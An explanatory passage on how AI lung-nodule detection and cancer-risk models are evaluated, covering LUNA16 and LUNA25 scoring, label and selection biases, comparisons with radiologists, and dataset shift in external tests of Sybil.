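Across all 1,000 nodules, sensitivity is 40 ÷ 50 = 80% and specificity is 850 ÷ 950 = 89%. Among the biopsied nodules alone, sensitivity is 32 ÷ 33 = 97% and specificity is 85 ÷ 165 = 52%. Counting only biopsied nodules therefore overstates the software's sensitivity and understates its specificity.

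Researchers could instead keep all 1,000 nodules and count every one without a biopsy as benign. Specificity would return to 859 ÷ 967 = 89%. Sensitivity would stay at 97% because nine of the ten cancers the software missed would now count as correct negative results.

Follow-up reduces this problem, because a cancer that was never biopsied will usually grow until someone notices it. According to the Cancer Imaging Archive, the NLST recorded lung cancers until 31 December 2009, years after the first scans. The trial therefore has outcomes for people whose scans looked normal as well as those who had a biopsy.

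If follow-up is too short, or people drop out, some cancers keep a benign label. If the software flags one of these cancers, the result counts as a false alarm and lowers measured specificity. If it misses one, the result counts as correct, which makes measured sensitivity too high. Very long follow-up lowers measured sensitivity because much later tumours count as misses, as in NELSON's 59% sensitivity.

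*Designing UNICORN* (2026) describes a benchmark for medical imaging models that includes 533 nodules from a Danish screening trial. Nodules labelled as cancer need confirmation under the microscope, and those labelled benign need at least two years of follow-up scans. The benign nodules come only from people without lung cancer. This makes the labels more reliable, but the benchmark doesn't test the difficult task of deciding which of a cancer patient's nodules is the tumour.

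Even in the NLST, few of the people without cancer had a biopsy to confirm it. The Radiological Society of North America's page *National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) CT images* describes how one research team chose cancer-free cases for an experiment with radiologists. They took 54 people with negative biopsies and added 150 others, 30 from each of five groups that ranged from no nodule to nodules of 15 mm or more. Large benign nodules are much more common in this selection than in ordinary screening, so a false alarm rate measured on it would probably overstate the rate in practice.

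### How LUNA16 scores a detector

LUNA16 tests detection only. For each scan, a program submits a list of marks, each with a position and a score. A mark is a hit if it lies within one radius of a nodule's centre, which is 3 mm for a nodule 6 mm across. Most other marks are false positives.

The free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve plots sensitivity, here the share of nodules found, against the average number of false positives per scan as the detection threshold falls. The LUNA16 score is the average sensitivity at seven points on this curve. The first point is at an average of 1/8 of a false positive per scan, and the rate doubles at each further point until it reaches 8.

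CUMedVis, a program that did well in the part of the contest where the organisers supplied a list of candidate locations, can serve as an example. Over 888 scans, 1/8 of a false positive per scan is 111 in total. To find the first point, the scoring script in effect sorts all the marks by score and goes down the list until it reaches 111 false positives. By then CUMedVis had found 67.7% of the 1,186 nodules, or about 803. At one false positive per scan it had found 97.2%, or about 1,153. Setio and colleagues give all seven values:

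| False positives per scan | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 67.7% | 83.4% | 92.7% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

(67.7% + 83.4% + 92.7% + 97.2% + 98.1% + 98.3% + 98.3%) ÷ 7 = 90.8%, a score of 0.908

The average can hide differences that matter to a clinic. Another program, JackFPR, had a lower overall score of 0.872, but its sensitivity was 73.4% at a rate of one false positive per eight scans. A clinic that wanted very few false alarms would have found about 68 more nodules with JackFPR than with the higher-ranked program.

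Average scores can also obscure differences between types of nodule. VisiaCTLung scored 0.715 on all nodules but 0.033 on the 64 hazy ones with no solid part. It missed nearly all of these, but they made up only 5% of the total, so the misses had little effect on its overall score. Doctors take such nodules seriously because some are slow-growing cancers.

The score also does not depend on which nodules were cancer. Missing a harmless 4 mm nodule lowers it as much as missing a 20 mm tumour. Marks that the program places on the 1,104 nodules that only one or two radiologists had marked, or on thousands of smaller or non-nodular findings, do not affect the score. The organisers had a good reason for this, since experts disagree about what a nodule is. But a radiologist using the software would still have to look at all of those marks.

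LUNA16's reference labels also contain mistakes. Setio and colleagues combined the best programs, set the combined system to average one false positive per four scans, and examined the 222 detections that the labels counted as false positives. Four expert readers judged the plausible ones, and at least three of the four accepted 69 as nodules of 3 mm or more. LUNA16's labels require the same majority, so by that standard nearly a third of the 222 were nodules that the original radiologists had missed.

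### How scores become too high

**Overlap between training and test data.** A network can memorise details of its training scans. If the test set includes another scan of the same patient, a high score may partly reflect that memory. LIDC-IDRI contains two scans each for eight patients, which its creators realised only after finishing the project, according to The Cancer Imaging Archive. To guard against this problem, the LUNA16 organisers divided patients, not scans, into ten groups. Contestants trained on nine groups and tested on the tenth, repeating this until every group had been the test set (cross-validation).

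Even with cross-validation, a network can be tested on scans it has already trained on. One LUNA16 team had to withdraw its excellent results because its program failed to reset the network's weights properly between rounds, so the network kept what it had learned from scans used to test it later. The public part of LUNA25 also has to be split carefully, because it has almost two scans per person on average and the same nodule can appear in both.

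LUNA16's scans and answers were both public, so contestants could keep adjusting a program until it did well on those particular scans. Chance alone would then raise the scores. For example, if a team tries 20 equally good versions, and luck shifts each version's score independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of the 20 will score about 0.019 too high on average.

Scores climbed quickly. JianPeiCAD scored 0.776 in the 2016 paper. In December 2017 it had 0.950 on the LUNA16 leaderboard, which lists eight entries for it. Much of that gain may be real progress, but we can't tell from scores on a public test set.

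In LUNA16's *Announcement (Sept 1, 2017)*, the organisers complained of submissions that looked "too good to be true". One of their checks used real nodules that the answers wrongly listed as something else. A program that had not trained on the answers should give these nodules fairly high scores, so one that did very well overall but gave them extremely low scores had probably trained on the answers. The organisers thought most such errors were accidental, but they could not keep investigating them. In *Announcement (Jan 3, 2018)*, van Ginneken, Setio and Jacobs (2018) closed the contest to new entries. The data and the scoring script are still available, so researchers now score their own programs.

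Studies that use LUNA16 do not always follow its original scoring rules. *JECT* (2026), for example, evaluates a chest CT model on 622 of the LUNA16 scans. It divides the lungs into 24 mm cells and counts correct cells instead of correct marks, but averages over the same seven false-positive rates. The paper states that this is not the LUNA16 protocol, but a reader who saw only the score in a table could easily miss the difference.

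The LUNA16 organisers discarded 130 of the 1,018 LIDC-IDRI scans because the slices were more than 3 mm thick, unevenly spaced or missing. The choice was sensible, since guidelines recommend thin slices for assessing nodules, but a LUNA16 score doesn't measure performance on the thick-slice scans that some hospitals still have. Tushar and colleagues found that their detector, trained on Duke scans, did better on LUNA16 than on Duke's own test set, and they suspect that LUNA16's exclusion of some nodules was one reason. Studies can also exclude scans when preparing the data, as *JECT* did when it used 4,003 of the 4,069 public LUNA25 scans. If software does worse on the excluded scans, its results on the rest overstate its accuracy.

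Das (2026), in *Disentangling Lung-Cancer CT/LDCT AI*, reviewed 278 studies, of which 28.4% reported a test on outside data. Das could not say how many separate groups of patients the studies represented, because many publications may share the same data. Similar results from several papers that all use LIDC-IDRI are therefore not independent confirmations.

Dataset names can be misleading. LUNA16 is part of LIDC-IDRI, and the public half of LUNA25 comes from the NLST, which supplied training scans for Google's model and many others. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* reports results on a "LUNA25 test partition" of 581 nodules. The researchers took this partition from the public data, so it is not the contest's hidden test set. Their results on all the Duke nodules are more informative. Overlap between training and test data is harder to rule out for foundation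 models, because their developers may have included a public test set in a huge training collection.

A high score on LUNA16 does not guarantee a similar score on other data. Tushar and Lo tested a widely used detector trained on LUNA16 on four newer test sets, using the seven-point measure. It scored between 0.51 and 0.63, while the best LUNA16 entries had reached 0.95. Inflated LUNA16 scores are only one possible explanation for the gap, because the programs differ and the newer sets have different rules about which nodules count.

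### LUNA25

When the LUNA16 organisers stopped accepting most entries in 2017, they suggested a new contest in which teams would submit their software and never see the test scans. LUNA25 works this way, but its task differs from LUNA16's. The program receives the position of a nodule and estimates the risk that it is cancer, as the PanCan model does.

Teams could download the public NLST scans and train on them for four months. According to LUNA25's *Phases* page, each team could submit its program up to 15 times, and the organisers ran it on a hidden tuning set and published the score. Each team then had one attempt on a separate hidden test set. A team could tune its program to the first set, but this would not help it much on the second.

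The test nodules come from screening trials and are labelled by patient outcome rather than opinion. In *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation*, Peeters, Obreja and colleagues (2026) used 156 malignant and 312 benign nodules, all 5 to 15 mm across. They matched the benign nodules to the malignant ones by size. Otherwise, a program could do well just by giving larger nodules higher scores.

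Measured accuracy falls considerably when the benign nodules in a test set match the cancers in size. *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules* (2021) reports that the Venkadesh classifier had an AUC of 0.96 with randomly selected benign nodules and 0.86 with size-matched ones. Radiologists' AUC also fell, from 0.90 to 0.82. LUNA25's best program reached 0.78, on a much harder test than the one that produced the 0.96.

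A third of the nodules in LUNA25's test set are malignant, compared with 2.3% (180 of 7,794) in *External test of a deep learning algorithm*, which pooled the Danish, Italian and Dutch–Belgian screening trials. LUNA25 ranks programs by AUC alone, according to its *Task for AI* page, so a program's predicted risks could be far too high for a real clinic without affecting its rank.

All the test scans in LUNA25 are also first scans, so the contest cannot show how well a program uses a nodule's growth. The 62-year-old woman's 9 mm nodule would fit LUNA25 at her first visit, but not three months later, when the change in its size would be her radiologist's most useful evidence. LUNA25 doesn't test detection either, because every nodule has already been found.

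The hidden set will also gradually become a less reliable test. The organisers now let new teams pay to run programs on it, and later teams learn a little from each published score about what works on those 468 nodules. The patients are not entirely new to research either, because the Danish trial also supplied the test nodules for UNICORN. The hidden scans date from 2004 to 2018, and the public training scans come from people who enrolled between 2002 and 2004. Scanners and the software that builds their images have changed since then, so even a fair result on LUNA25 reflects performance on older images.

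## Do the models beat radiologists on stored scans?

Researchers compare software with radiologists by giving both the same stored scans and checking their answers against what happened to the patients. The comparisons below test the software on its own, not as an aid to radiologists.

### Google's model and six radiologists

In the best-known comparison, from 2019, Google's model had an AUC of 0.944 on 6,716 NLST cases and did about as well on 1,139 cases from an independent clinical set. Ardila and colleagues also ran two reader studies, in which several radiologists read the same stored cases. The six US radiologists averaged eight years' experience, according to Ridley's *Google AI accurately assesses CT lung screening scans*. They received each patient's demographic details and clinical history, while the model had only the images.

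When no earlier scan was available, the model did better than all six radiologists. Its false-positive rate was 11 percentage points lower than theirs, and its false-negative rate was 5 points lower. When an earlier scan was available, the model performed about as well as they did.

The model outperformed the radiologists only when no earlier scan was available. Without one, a radiologist cannot check whether a nodule has grown and has to judge it by its appearance. Someone scanned yearly from age 50 to 80 has one first scan and up to 30 later ones, so most readings in an established programme would resemble the study in which the model and the radiologists tied. The model's lead would matter more in a new programme, where most scans are first scans.

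Colin Jacobs and Bram van Ginneken, who had both worked on LUNA16, published a reply to Google. They argued that the claims were too strong and that the model needed further validation, according to a summary by Radboudumc (2019), the Dutch university hospital where they worked. They added that clinics could use such a model only if screening guidelines accepted recommendations from a proprietary system that nobody could inspect.

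In smaller comparisons over the next few years, models and radiologists also performed about equally. Jacobs and other researchers compared three of the top programs from the 2017 Data Science Bowl with 11 radiologists, and two of the programs matched the radiologists, Health Imaging reported. In *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules*, the Venkadesh classifier scored higher than thoracic radiologists in two comparisons, but neither difference was statistically significant, and each test set contained only 59 cancers.

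### Three European trials

In a much larger 2025 study, *External Test of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Risk*, Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues compared a deep-learning classifier with a formula, the PanCan model, rather than with radiologists. They used the first scans of 4,146 people from the Danish, Italian and Dutch–Belgian screening trials. The classifier had been trained on NLST nodules.

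| Benign nodules in the test | Cancers counted | Classifier AUC | PanCan AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,614 | Diagnosed within 1 year | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All 7,614 | Diagnosed within 2 years | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All 7,614 | All 180 found during screening | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 2,086 of 5 to 15 mm | Diagnosed within 1 year | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 2,086 of 5 to 15 mm | Diagnosed within 2 years | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 2,086 of 5 to 15 mm | All 129 found during screening | 0.90 | 0.86 |
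| 360 matched to the cancers in size | All 180 found during screening | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The deep-learning classifier and the older PanCan formula both had an AUC of 0.98. The classifier was clearly better on indeterminate nodules, and far better when the benign nodules were as large as the cancers. PanCan relies heavily on nodule size, so it did little better than guessing on these size-matched nodules.

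RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* describes individual cases. A 74-year-old man had a 9.7 mm cancer, to which the classifier assigned a risk of 32.3% and PanCan 3.2%. Under the 6% rule in the International Lung Screening Trial, doctors using the PanCan score would not have called him back after three months. A 50-year-old woman had a benign 19 mm nodule, to which the classifier assigned a risk of 4.7% and PanCan 32.7%. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the classifier's successes, so they don't show how often PanCan was right and the classifier wrong.

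Antonissen and colleagues also compared how many false alarms each method would cause with its threshold set to catch every cancer diagnosed within a year. At those thresholds, the classifier put 68.1% of the benign cases in the low-risk group, compared with 47.4% for PanCan. Among the 2,086 benign nodules, the classifier would cause about 665 false alarms, 39.4% fewer than PanCan's 1,097.

That threshold came from the test results themselves, however. If a clinic sets the threshold just below the lowest score among n cancers, the chance that the next similar cancer scores lower still is

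1 ÷ (n + 1)

There were at most 129 such cancers among the indeterminate nodules, so a clinic that adopted this threshold should expect to miss at least 1 in 130 cancers of the same kind, plus some of the slower ones that take more than a year to diagnose. That would still be a very good result, but the 100% sensitivity applies only to the patients studied.

### Why one model can score both 0.98 and 0.79

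Part of the drop from 0.98 to 0.79 comes from the choice of cancers, because the 0.98 covers only those diagnosed within a year and the 0.79 covers all 180. With all 180 cancers in both tests, the drop is from 0.94 to 0.79, and it comes from the benign nodules.

Because the AUC counts pairs of cancers and benign nodules, it is an average over the benign cases. If the benign cases fall into an easy group and a hard group, then

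AUC = (easy share × AUC on easy cases) + (hard share × AUC on hard cases)

Suppose that 90% of the benign nodules are easy, perhaps because they are tiny, and the model ranks them below the cancers 99.5% of the time. The other 10% look much like cancers, and the model gets those pairs right 79% of the time. The total is

(0.90 × 0.995) + (0.10 × 0.79) = 0.97

The same model tested on the hard group alone would score 0.79. The score changes because the case mix, the blend of easy and hard cases in the test, is different.

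The same sum works on the European results. The 360 matched nodules make up 4.7% of the 7,614 benign ones. For the overall AUC to be 0.94, the classifier must have scored about 0.95 on the remaining 95.3%. If it had merely guessed on the matched nodules, its overall AUC would have dropped only to about 0.93. An overall AUC can therefore be high whether or not a model is any good at the hard cases. PanCan also comes out at about 0.95 on the remaining nodules, so nearly all of the difference between the two methods lies in those 360. (The published AUCs are rounded, so these figures are approximate.)

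For the 62-year-old woman with the 9 mm nodule, the figures that come closest are the 0.90 to 0.95 measured on indeterminate nodules as they actually occur. The 0.98 is too high for her case because it includes 4 mm nodules, which her doctor doesn't need help with. Larger nodules are more often cancer, and a doctor can use that fact, so the 0.79 from the size-matched test is too low. Size-matched tests are better for finding out whether software adds anything to a measurement of the nodule's size, and this classifier did.

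### A system that finds nodules and scores them

Like radiologists, the Median Technologies system has to find nodules as well as judge them. In December 2025, Bodard and colleagues reported that it far outperformed radiologists on scans from 481 NLST participants, 132 of whom had cancer. Twenty radiologists, each with at least a year's experience of chest CT, divided the work so that each scan was read four times. They marked nodules and rated how likely each was to be cancer, and the highest rating became the patient's score.

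The system had an AUC of 0.975, compared with 0.89 for the radiologists. At one false positive for every two scans, the system found 98.5% of the malignant nodules and the radiologists 82.4%. The radiologists completely overlooked 8.2% of the malignant nodules. The system found all of these, which averaged 7.3 mm across.

The pooled AUC of 0.89 slightly understates the radiologists' accuracy because it combines everyone's ratings. If one radiologist's "60%" means the same as another's "40%", the pooled ranking gets worse even when each of them ranks patients well. Twelve of the radiologists read enough cancers to be scored separately. Their AUCs ranged from 0.844 to 0.940, with an average of 0.906, and the system had a higher AUC than each of them on the same patients.

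The choice of cancers is a bigger concern. Bodard and colleagues left out large masses, tumours in the centre of the chest, and patients whose only malignant nodules were purely hazy. They also left out patients whose cancer their own radiologists could not identify on the scan. The system is not designed for hazy nodules or central tumours, but radiologists in a clinic have to deal with them.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the researchers had kept 20 more cancers on which the system was only guessing:

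((132 × 0.975) + (20 × 0.5)) ÷ 152 = 0.91

If the radiologists did as well on those 20 as on the rest, as they might with hazy cancers, their AUC would stay at 0.89 and the system's lead would almost disappear. If the radiologists were guessing too, as they might be with cancers that nobody could identify, their AUC would fall to 0.84 and the lead would hardly change. The exclusions raise the system's score, but their effect on the comparison depends on which kind of cancer was more common.

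The study reports P < 0.0001 for nearly every comparison, but those P-values are not reliable evidence of a difference. The researchers resampled the patients 5,000 times and then ran a statistical test that treated the 5,000 results as separate observations. With that method, a difference one-tenth the size of the standard error is enough for P < 0.0001. The lead over radiologists is large enough to be significant in a proper test. Some smaller differences are less certain, such as the system's 0.980 against 0.962 for Google's model on a set with 54 cancers.

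Bodard and colleagues also reused the readings of Google's six radiologists. When those radiologists had an earlier scan, the system's AUC was 0.967 and theirs was 0.893, although the system used only the current scan. This seems to contradict the tie that Google reported, but the set had just 24 cancers, and the radiologists' AUC was calculated from six Lung-RADS categories. If a radiologist puts a cancer and a benign nodule in category 4A, the pair counts as half right even if she thought the cancer looked worse, so the AUC can understate how well radiologists tell the two apart.

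For nodules that took at least 400 days to double in volume or did not grow, the system's AUC on scans taken a year earlier was 0.908, compared with 0.861 for radiologists who had the later scan. Radiologists with the later scan did better on fast-growing nodules. This suggests that the software could allow some earlier diagnoses, but nobody knows at the first scan which nodules will grow slowly.

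All of these comparisons with radiologists use NLST scans, and the system trained on other patients from the same trial. Its AUC was 0.945 on an independent set of 273 patients and 0.874 in the European part of that set, where every patient had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Most of the researchers work for Median and own its stock, but the team has released the system's predictions and scoring code so that others can check the results.

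Studies that compare only detection have mixed results. In a congress abstract from the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session*, Bennani and colleagues report that software from the French company Gleamer, which funded the study, narrowly outperformed four radiologists. On 250 scans, the software found 79% of nodules with 0.30 false positives per scan, while the radiologists averaged 72% with 0.34.

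Radiologists outperformed two commercial systems on 102 routine scans with thick, 5 mm slices, according to *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*. The radiologists found between 90.4% and 94.3% of the nodules and masses, and the systems found between 80.2% and 89.2%. The systems also produced more false positives, at least five per scan, while every radiologist averaged fewer than four.

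### LUNA25 and its 65 radiologists

The LUNA25 contest provides the best evidence on judging nodules because it had a hidden test set and a much larger group of radiologists. In their protocol, *Benchmarking of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists for Lung Cancer Screening in CT*, the organisers had predicted only that the best software would be no worse than the average radiologist.

The winning program did better than the average radiologist. On 300 nodules, 100 of them malignant, it had an AUC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.84), while the 65 radiologists averaged 0.70 (0.65 to 0.74), Peeters and colleagues reported in June 2026. The program came from a German start-up and outscored 62 of the 65 radiologists, according to Radboudumc's *AI estimates cancer risk in difficult lung nodules better than radiologists* (2026). An individual radiologist's AUC on 300 nodules has a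 margin of error of about 0.06 either way, so the exact count of 62 is partly luck.

Peeters and colleagues also converted the radiologists' judgments to a yes or no, counting "intermediate" and "high" risk as positive. When set to match the radiologists' specificity, the software correctly classified 12% more malignant nodules. When set to match their sensitivity, it gave 20% fewer false positives. These gains come from two alternative settings, but the hospital's news item mentions them together, which could give the impression that a clinic would get both at once.

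The organisers originally planned an easier test, with all 818 benign nodules from the Danish trial and no matching for size. Their own algorithm had an AUC of 0.91 on that set, according to an early abstract in the ESR session. The winner would probably have scored above 0.9 on it too, and the reported result would have looked much better even though the software was the same.

The winner's 0.78 is also very close to the older classifier's 0.79 on size-matched nodules from the same three trials. The two sets differ, so this does not show that the programs are equally good, but it suggests that the contest did not greatly improve accuracy. Training on more scans of the same kind might not either. RSNA's *Model Predicts Lung Nodule Risk with Fewer Data* describes a similar classifier that did as well with 80% of its 16,077 training nodules as with all of them. With only 20%, it did nearly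 as well as 11 clinicians. Its developers recommend collecting rarer and more varied cases instead.

### How far selection flatters the winner

Peeters and colleagues chose the program with the highest AUC on all 468 hidden nodules, then compared it with radiologists on 300 of those nodules. A program can rank first partly because it happens to do well on those particular nodules, and that chance advantage carries over into the comparison. The radiologists' average has no such advantage because it includes all of them.

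The contest's rules limited how much the top score could be inflated. According to drepeeters (2025), in *Submissions to the Closed Testing Phase*, each team had only one attempt, and the organisers kept the scores hidden until the final phase was over. The top score still has the advantage of being the highest of several.

A rough calculation gives its size. By the standard formula, an AUC of 0.78 on 156 cancers and 312 benign nodules has a standard error of about 0.024. If ten equally good programs competed and luck affected each one separately, the winner's score would on average be too high by

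1.54 × 0.024 = 0.037

where 1.54 is the average value of the highest of ten random draws, in standard errors. This overstates the problem. All the programs faced the same nodules, so an unusually hard set would lower every score, including the radiologists'. If three-quarters of the variance is shared in this way, the excess halves to about 0.018. It shrinks further if some of the programs were simply worse than others.

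The true lead might therefore be about 0.06 rather than 0.08. Even subtracting the pessimistic figure of 0.037 would leave about half of the 0.08 lead, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the result. The organisers could have avoided this uncertainty by choosing the winner by its performance on the 168 nodules that the radiologists did not read.

### What the radiologists had to work with

The test conditions are a more serious limit on what the lead means. For each case, LUNA25's *Reader Study* gave radiologists the scan, the patient's age and sex, and the volume and diameter of one nodule, but no earlier scan and no smoking or family history. The benign nodules matched the cancers in size, so the measurements did little to help tell them apart.

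The radiologists then gave a risk score from 0 to 100 and chose regular screening, short-term follow-up or immediate follow-up. Radiologists make such follow-up decisions all the time in the clinic but seldom have to say whether a nodule's risk is 35 or 40. Such fine distinctions improve the AUC, and a program makes them automatically. The yes-or-no comparison depends less on them, and the software was ahead there too.

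The radiologists' answers also didn't affect any patient's health. A radiologist reading her 250th nodule in an experiment may look less carefully than she would for a patient, or more carefully than she could on a busy day. She may also call more nodules suspicious if she notices that a third of them are malignant, an unusually high share. That would change her sensitivity and specificity, but wouldn't necessarily make her rank the nodules less accurately.

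More importantly, a radiologist in a screening programme can wait for a second scan. LUNA25 measured radiologists' judgement from the first scan, so its 0.70 is not their accuracy in screening. The software would also benefit from another scan if its developers had designed it to use one. The Google study is the main direct test of radiologists and software that both have another scan, and they tied.

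### What the comparisons establish

On stored scans, the best programs are better than the average radiologist at estimating from a single screening scan whether a nodule of 5 to 15 mm is cancer. The LUNA25 result supports this even after allowing for selection. The evidence that programs are better at the whole task of finding and judging nodules is weaker, because it comes largely from one company's study, which left out several kinds of cancer. The evidence is divided on whether programs are still better when radiologists have an earlier scan.

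The advantage is also modest in practice. Given a cancer and a benign nodule of similar size, the LUNA25 winner would pick out the cancer 78 times in 100 and the average radiologist 70 times, so both would often be wrong. At the 62-year-old woman's first visit, the program's score would probably be a better guide to her 9 mm nodule than an average radiologist's impression. But it would not be reliable enough to justify sending her home for a year or straight to surgery, so she would still need the scan in three months.

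## Does the accuracy hold in other hospitals, on other scanners and in other people?

Most of the models described so far were trained on the NLST's scans of heavy smokers. A hospital that installs one today will use it on newer scanners and often on different kinds of patients. Researchers check whether a model stays accurate with an external test, which uses data from hospitals or trials that supplied none of the training data. Some models do well, such as the Venkadesh classifier, which still ranked nodules accurately when Antonissen and colleagues tested it on three European trials. Others lose accuracy because of dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

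### Three kinds of dataset shift

**The images change.** Suppose a solid nodule 4 mm across, at 40 HU, lies in healthy lung at −850 HU. On 1 mm slices, the voxels at its centre contain only nodule and measure 40 HU. A 5 mm slice that contains the whole nodule averages 4 mm of nodule with 1 mm of lung:

(0.8 × 40) + (0.2 × −850) = −138 HU

If the nodule lies half in one slice and half in the next, the value in each drops to −494 HU. A small solid nodule can therefore look hazy or nearly vanish on thick slices.

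The reconstruction kernel, the filter the scanner's computer applies as it builds the slices, also changes how a nodule looks. A sharp kernel brings out both edges and noise, while a smooth one blurs them, so the same nodule can look spiky on one scan and rounded on another. Noise increases at lower doses, roughly with the inverse square root of the dose, so a 1.5 millisievert screening scan is about 2.3 times as noisy as an 8 millisievert diagnostic scan if nothing else differs. Scanner makers have their own kernels and noise-reduction software. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* cites earlier work in which Sybil's risk scores changed with slice thickness and kernel.

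**The share of people with cancer varies between groups.** In the NLST data that Google used in 2018, about 4% of people had confirmed lung cancer. Among people scanned as part of a health check, it can be below 1%. If cancers and harmless nodules look the same in both groups, a model moved from the first group to the second will still rank patients well, but it will overestimate their risk.

**The link between a nodule's appearance and cancer varies between populations.** Tuberculosis often leaves scars and granulomas (small lumps of inflamed tissue) that can look like tumours. Where the disease is common, a spiky nodule is therefore less likely to be cancer than it was in the NLST, and a model may raise more false alarms. A model trained on heavy smokers may also miss cancers in people who have never smoked, because these often start as subsolid nodules, which are partly or wholly hazy,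 and its training data contain fewer of them. In some countries, many people with lung cancer have never smoked. AuntMinnie's *LDCT screening criteria miss majority of Korean lung cancer patients* reports that international criteria would have excluded 64.6% of 89,860 Koreans who developed lung cancer.

A new hospital may differ in all of these ways at once, so if a model does worse there, it is hard to find out why.

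### Sybil's external tests

Researchers have tested Sybil on more groups of people than most other models, partly because anyone can download it. Mikhael and colleagues tested it first on NLST scans they had kept out of training, then on scans from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston and Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan, where the patients included people who had never smoked. *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction* compared women with men in one health system, because most of the people in Sybil's training data were men.

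Two large tests followed in South Korea, where many people pay for a scan whether or not they smoke. *External Testing of a Deep Learning Model for Lung Cancer Risk* (Lee, Chae and colleagues, 2025) used scans from a single health-check centre. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Predict Future Lung Cancer Risk from a Single CT Scan?* (2025) describes the other test, led by the pulmonologist Yeon Wook Kim. Participants in both tests were 50 to 80 years old.

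Earlier US tests of Sybil used groups that were more than 90% white, according to ecancer's *Study validates AI lung cancer risk model Sybil in predominantly Black population* (2025). A later test used a Chicago screening programme in which 62% of participants were non-Hispanic Black, 16% non-Hispanic white, 13% Hispanic and 4% Asian.

| Test group | Size | Lung cancers | One-year AUC | Six-year figure |
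|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLST, held-out scans | 6,282 scans | – | 0.92 | 0.75 (C-index) |
| Boston | 8,821 scans | – | 0.86 | 0.81 (C-index) |
| Taiwan | 12,280 scans | – | 0.94 | 0.80 (C-index) |
| One health system, by sex | 10,573 scans | – | 0.89 women, 0.89 men | 0.87 women, 0.79 men |
| South Korea (Lee) | 18,057 people | 92 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| South Korea (Kim) | 21,087 people | 257 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
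| Chicago | 2,092 scans | 68 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The C-index, or concordance index, resembles the AUC but also uses the timing of each diagnosis. Of two people, the one diagnosed with cancer sooner should have the higher score. The C-index isn't directly comparable with the six-year AUCs below it.

The one-year AUC stays between 0.86 and 0.94 across these tests. This is good evidence that Sybil can rank people by short-term risk in quite different populations, as long as they are having low-dose screening scans. However, the tests were not all independent of Sybil's developers, because the group behind the Chicago test includes the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Mass General Brigham. *Sybil AI Model Demonstrates Strong Performance in Predicting Lung Cancer Risk* (Behrman, 2025) reports that the results remained strong among Black participants but gives no separate AUC for them.

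### Why the six-year figures are lower

In Chicago the AUC fell as the prediction period lengthened, from 0.94 for one year to 0.90, 0.86, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.79 for six. A cancer diagnosed within a year is usually already visible on the scan, but one diagnosed in year 6 may not have existed when the patient was scanned, in which case the model can use only indirect signs such as smoking damage.

Lee and colleagues reported Sybil's accuracy separately for cancers visible on the first scan and for future cancers. Among heavy smokers, its AUC was 0.94 for visible cancers and 0.70 for future ones. Among people who had never smoked or had smoked lightly, it was 0.89 for visible cancers and 0.56, little better than guessing, for future ones.

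Yee's *Open-source DL model does well for identifying lung cancer risk* describes one of the visible cancers. A 54-year-old man who smoked heavily had a 1.5 cm subsolid nodule, and Sybil put his risk of lung cancer at 13.1% within one year and 31.2% within six. Two years later the nodule had grown to 2 cm, and doctors diagnosed cancer. A one-year test would classify him as cancer-free and count his high score as an error, but a six-year test would count it as a success. So some of Sybil's success at predicting future cancers comes from detecting slow-growing tumours that are already there.

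This may also explain an apparent contradiction between the Korean studies. Kim's team reported a six-year AUC of 0.79 for people who had never smoked, far above the 0.56 in the other study. But the 0.79 covers visible and future cancers together. If Sybil did equally well in both studies and 70% of the cancers in Kim's group were already visible, the combined figure would be

(0.70 × 0.89) + (0.30 × 0.56) = 0.79

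The 70% is only a guess that makes the figures agree, though it is plausible for slow-growing subsolid cancers.

In the American Thoracic Society's *Deep Learning Can Predict Lung Cancer Risk from Single LDCT Scan* (2025), Kim suggests that Sybil could identify low-risk people who might benefit from stopping screening. The 0.56 is a reason for caution about using it this way for people who have never smoked. For them, a low score would mostly mean that the scan shows no cancer now, which a radiologist can already report, and would be little help in predicting cancer over the next six years.

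### What a few dozen cancers can show

A test on 18,057 people sounds very precise, but only 92 of them developed lung cancer. When healthy people greatly outnumber cancers, the standard error of an AUC depends almost entirely on n, the number of cancers:

standard error ≈ AUC × √[(1 − AUC) ÷ ((1 + AUC) × n)]

For an AUC of 0.94, the 95% margin of error is roughly 0.10 either way with 10 cancers, 0.065 with 25, and 0.02 with 250. Chicago's 68 cancers appeared over as much as ten years, so its one-year AUC must be based on fewer. If 25 appeared in the first year, the true AUC could be as low as 0.875, and the apparent advantage over Boston's 0.86 could be due to chance.

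The subgroups are smaller still. Lee and colleagues had 24 cancers among heavy smokers and 41 among people who had smoked lightly or never. Even if all of these were future cancers, the margins of error would be about 0.12 around the 0.70 for heavy smokers and 0.09 around the 0.56 for the others. The difference between the two groups could therefore be due to chance, but both figures are clearly lower than those for visible cancers.

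Sybil's six-year AUC was 0.87 for women (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 0.93) and 0.79 for men (0.72 to 0.86). The study reports P = 0.01 for the difference, but intervals this wide suggest weaker evidence of a real difference than that P value implies. Sybil was trained mostly on data from men, but the one-year figures give no sign that this put women at a disadvantage.

### Patients outside screening

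Sybil did much worse at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* tested it on 301 patients whose nodules had not shrunk for at least three months, 62 of whom had lung cancer. Its one-year AUC was 0.666, about the same as the PanCan model's 0.679.

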